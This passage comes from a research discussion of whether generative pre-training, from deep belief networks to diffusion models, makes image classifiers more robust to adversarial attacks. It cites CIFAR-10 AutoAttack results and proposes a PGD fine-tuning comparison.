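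This gain persisted under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Hendrycks and colleagues' network only from 57.4% to 54.92%. Mądry and colleagues' network, with almost the same clean accuracy, kept 44.04%. The two networks may differ in more than pre-training, but a gap of nearly 11 points is substantial. It is weak evidence about DBNs, though, because contrastive divergence does not train an RBM on adversarial examples.

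A more relevant test is ordinary generative pre-training followed by ordinary labelled training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) comes close to this design. It builds a classifier on a diffusion model's internal features and uses no adversarial training during fine-tuning. It reports good robustness, which depends on the layer used and the noise level. This is the best recent support for the idea behind DBNs, that learning to model the inputs first can produce features that are harder to exploit.

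There is some reason to think this could carry over. Like denoising auto-encoders, diffusion models learn by removing noise. Erhan and colleagues found that pre-training with denoising auto-encoders and with RBMs had similar effects on ordinary accuracy. But diffusion models learn from many levels of noise and have far more capacity than a stack of RBMs. If the classifier also adds random noise to each input, attacks on it need the same care as attacks on purifiers.

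Current research also uses generative models to improve adversarial training rather than replace it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* trains a classifier on adversarial examples, adds synthetic images from a diffusion model, and pushes the classifier's features towards those of the diffusion model. Both additions improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the trained classifier runs at normal speed.

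RBM features might help a DBN learn a robust solution during adversarial training, even if they offer little protection after ordinary fine-tuning. A simple test would be to fine-tune a DBN on PGD examples and compare it with an identical MLP trained the same way from random initial weights.
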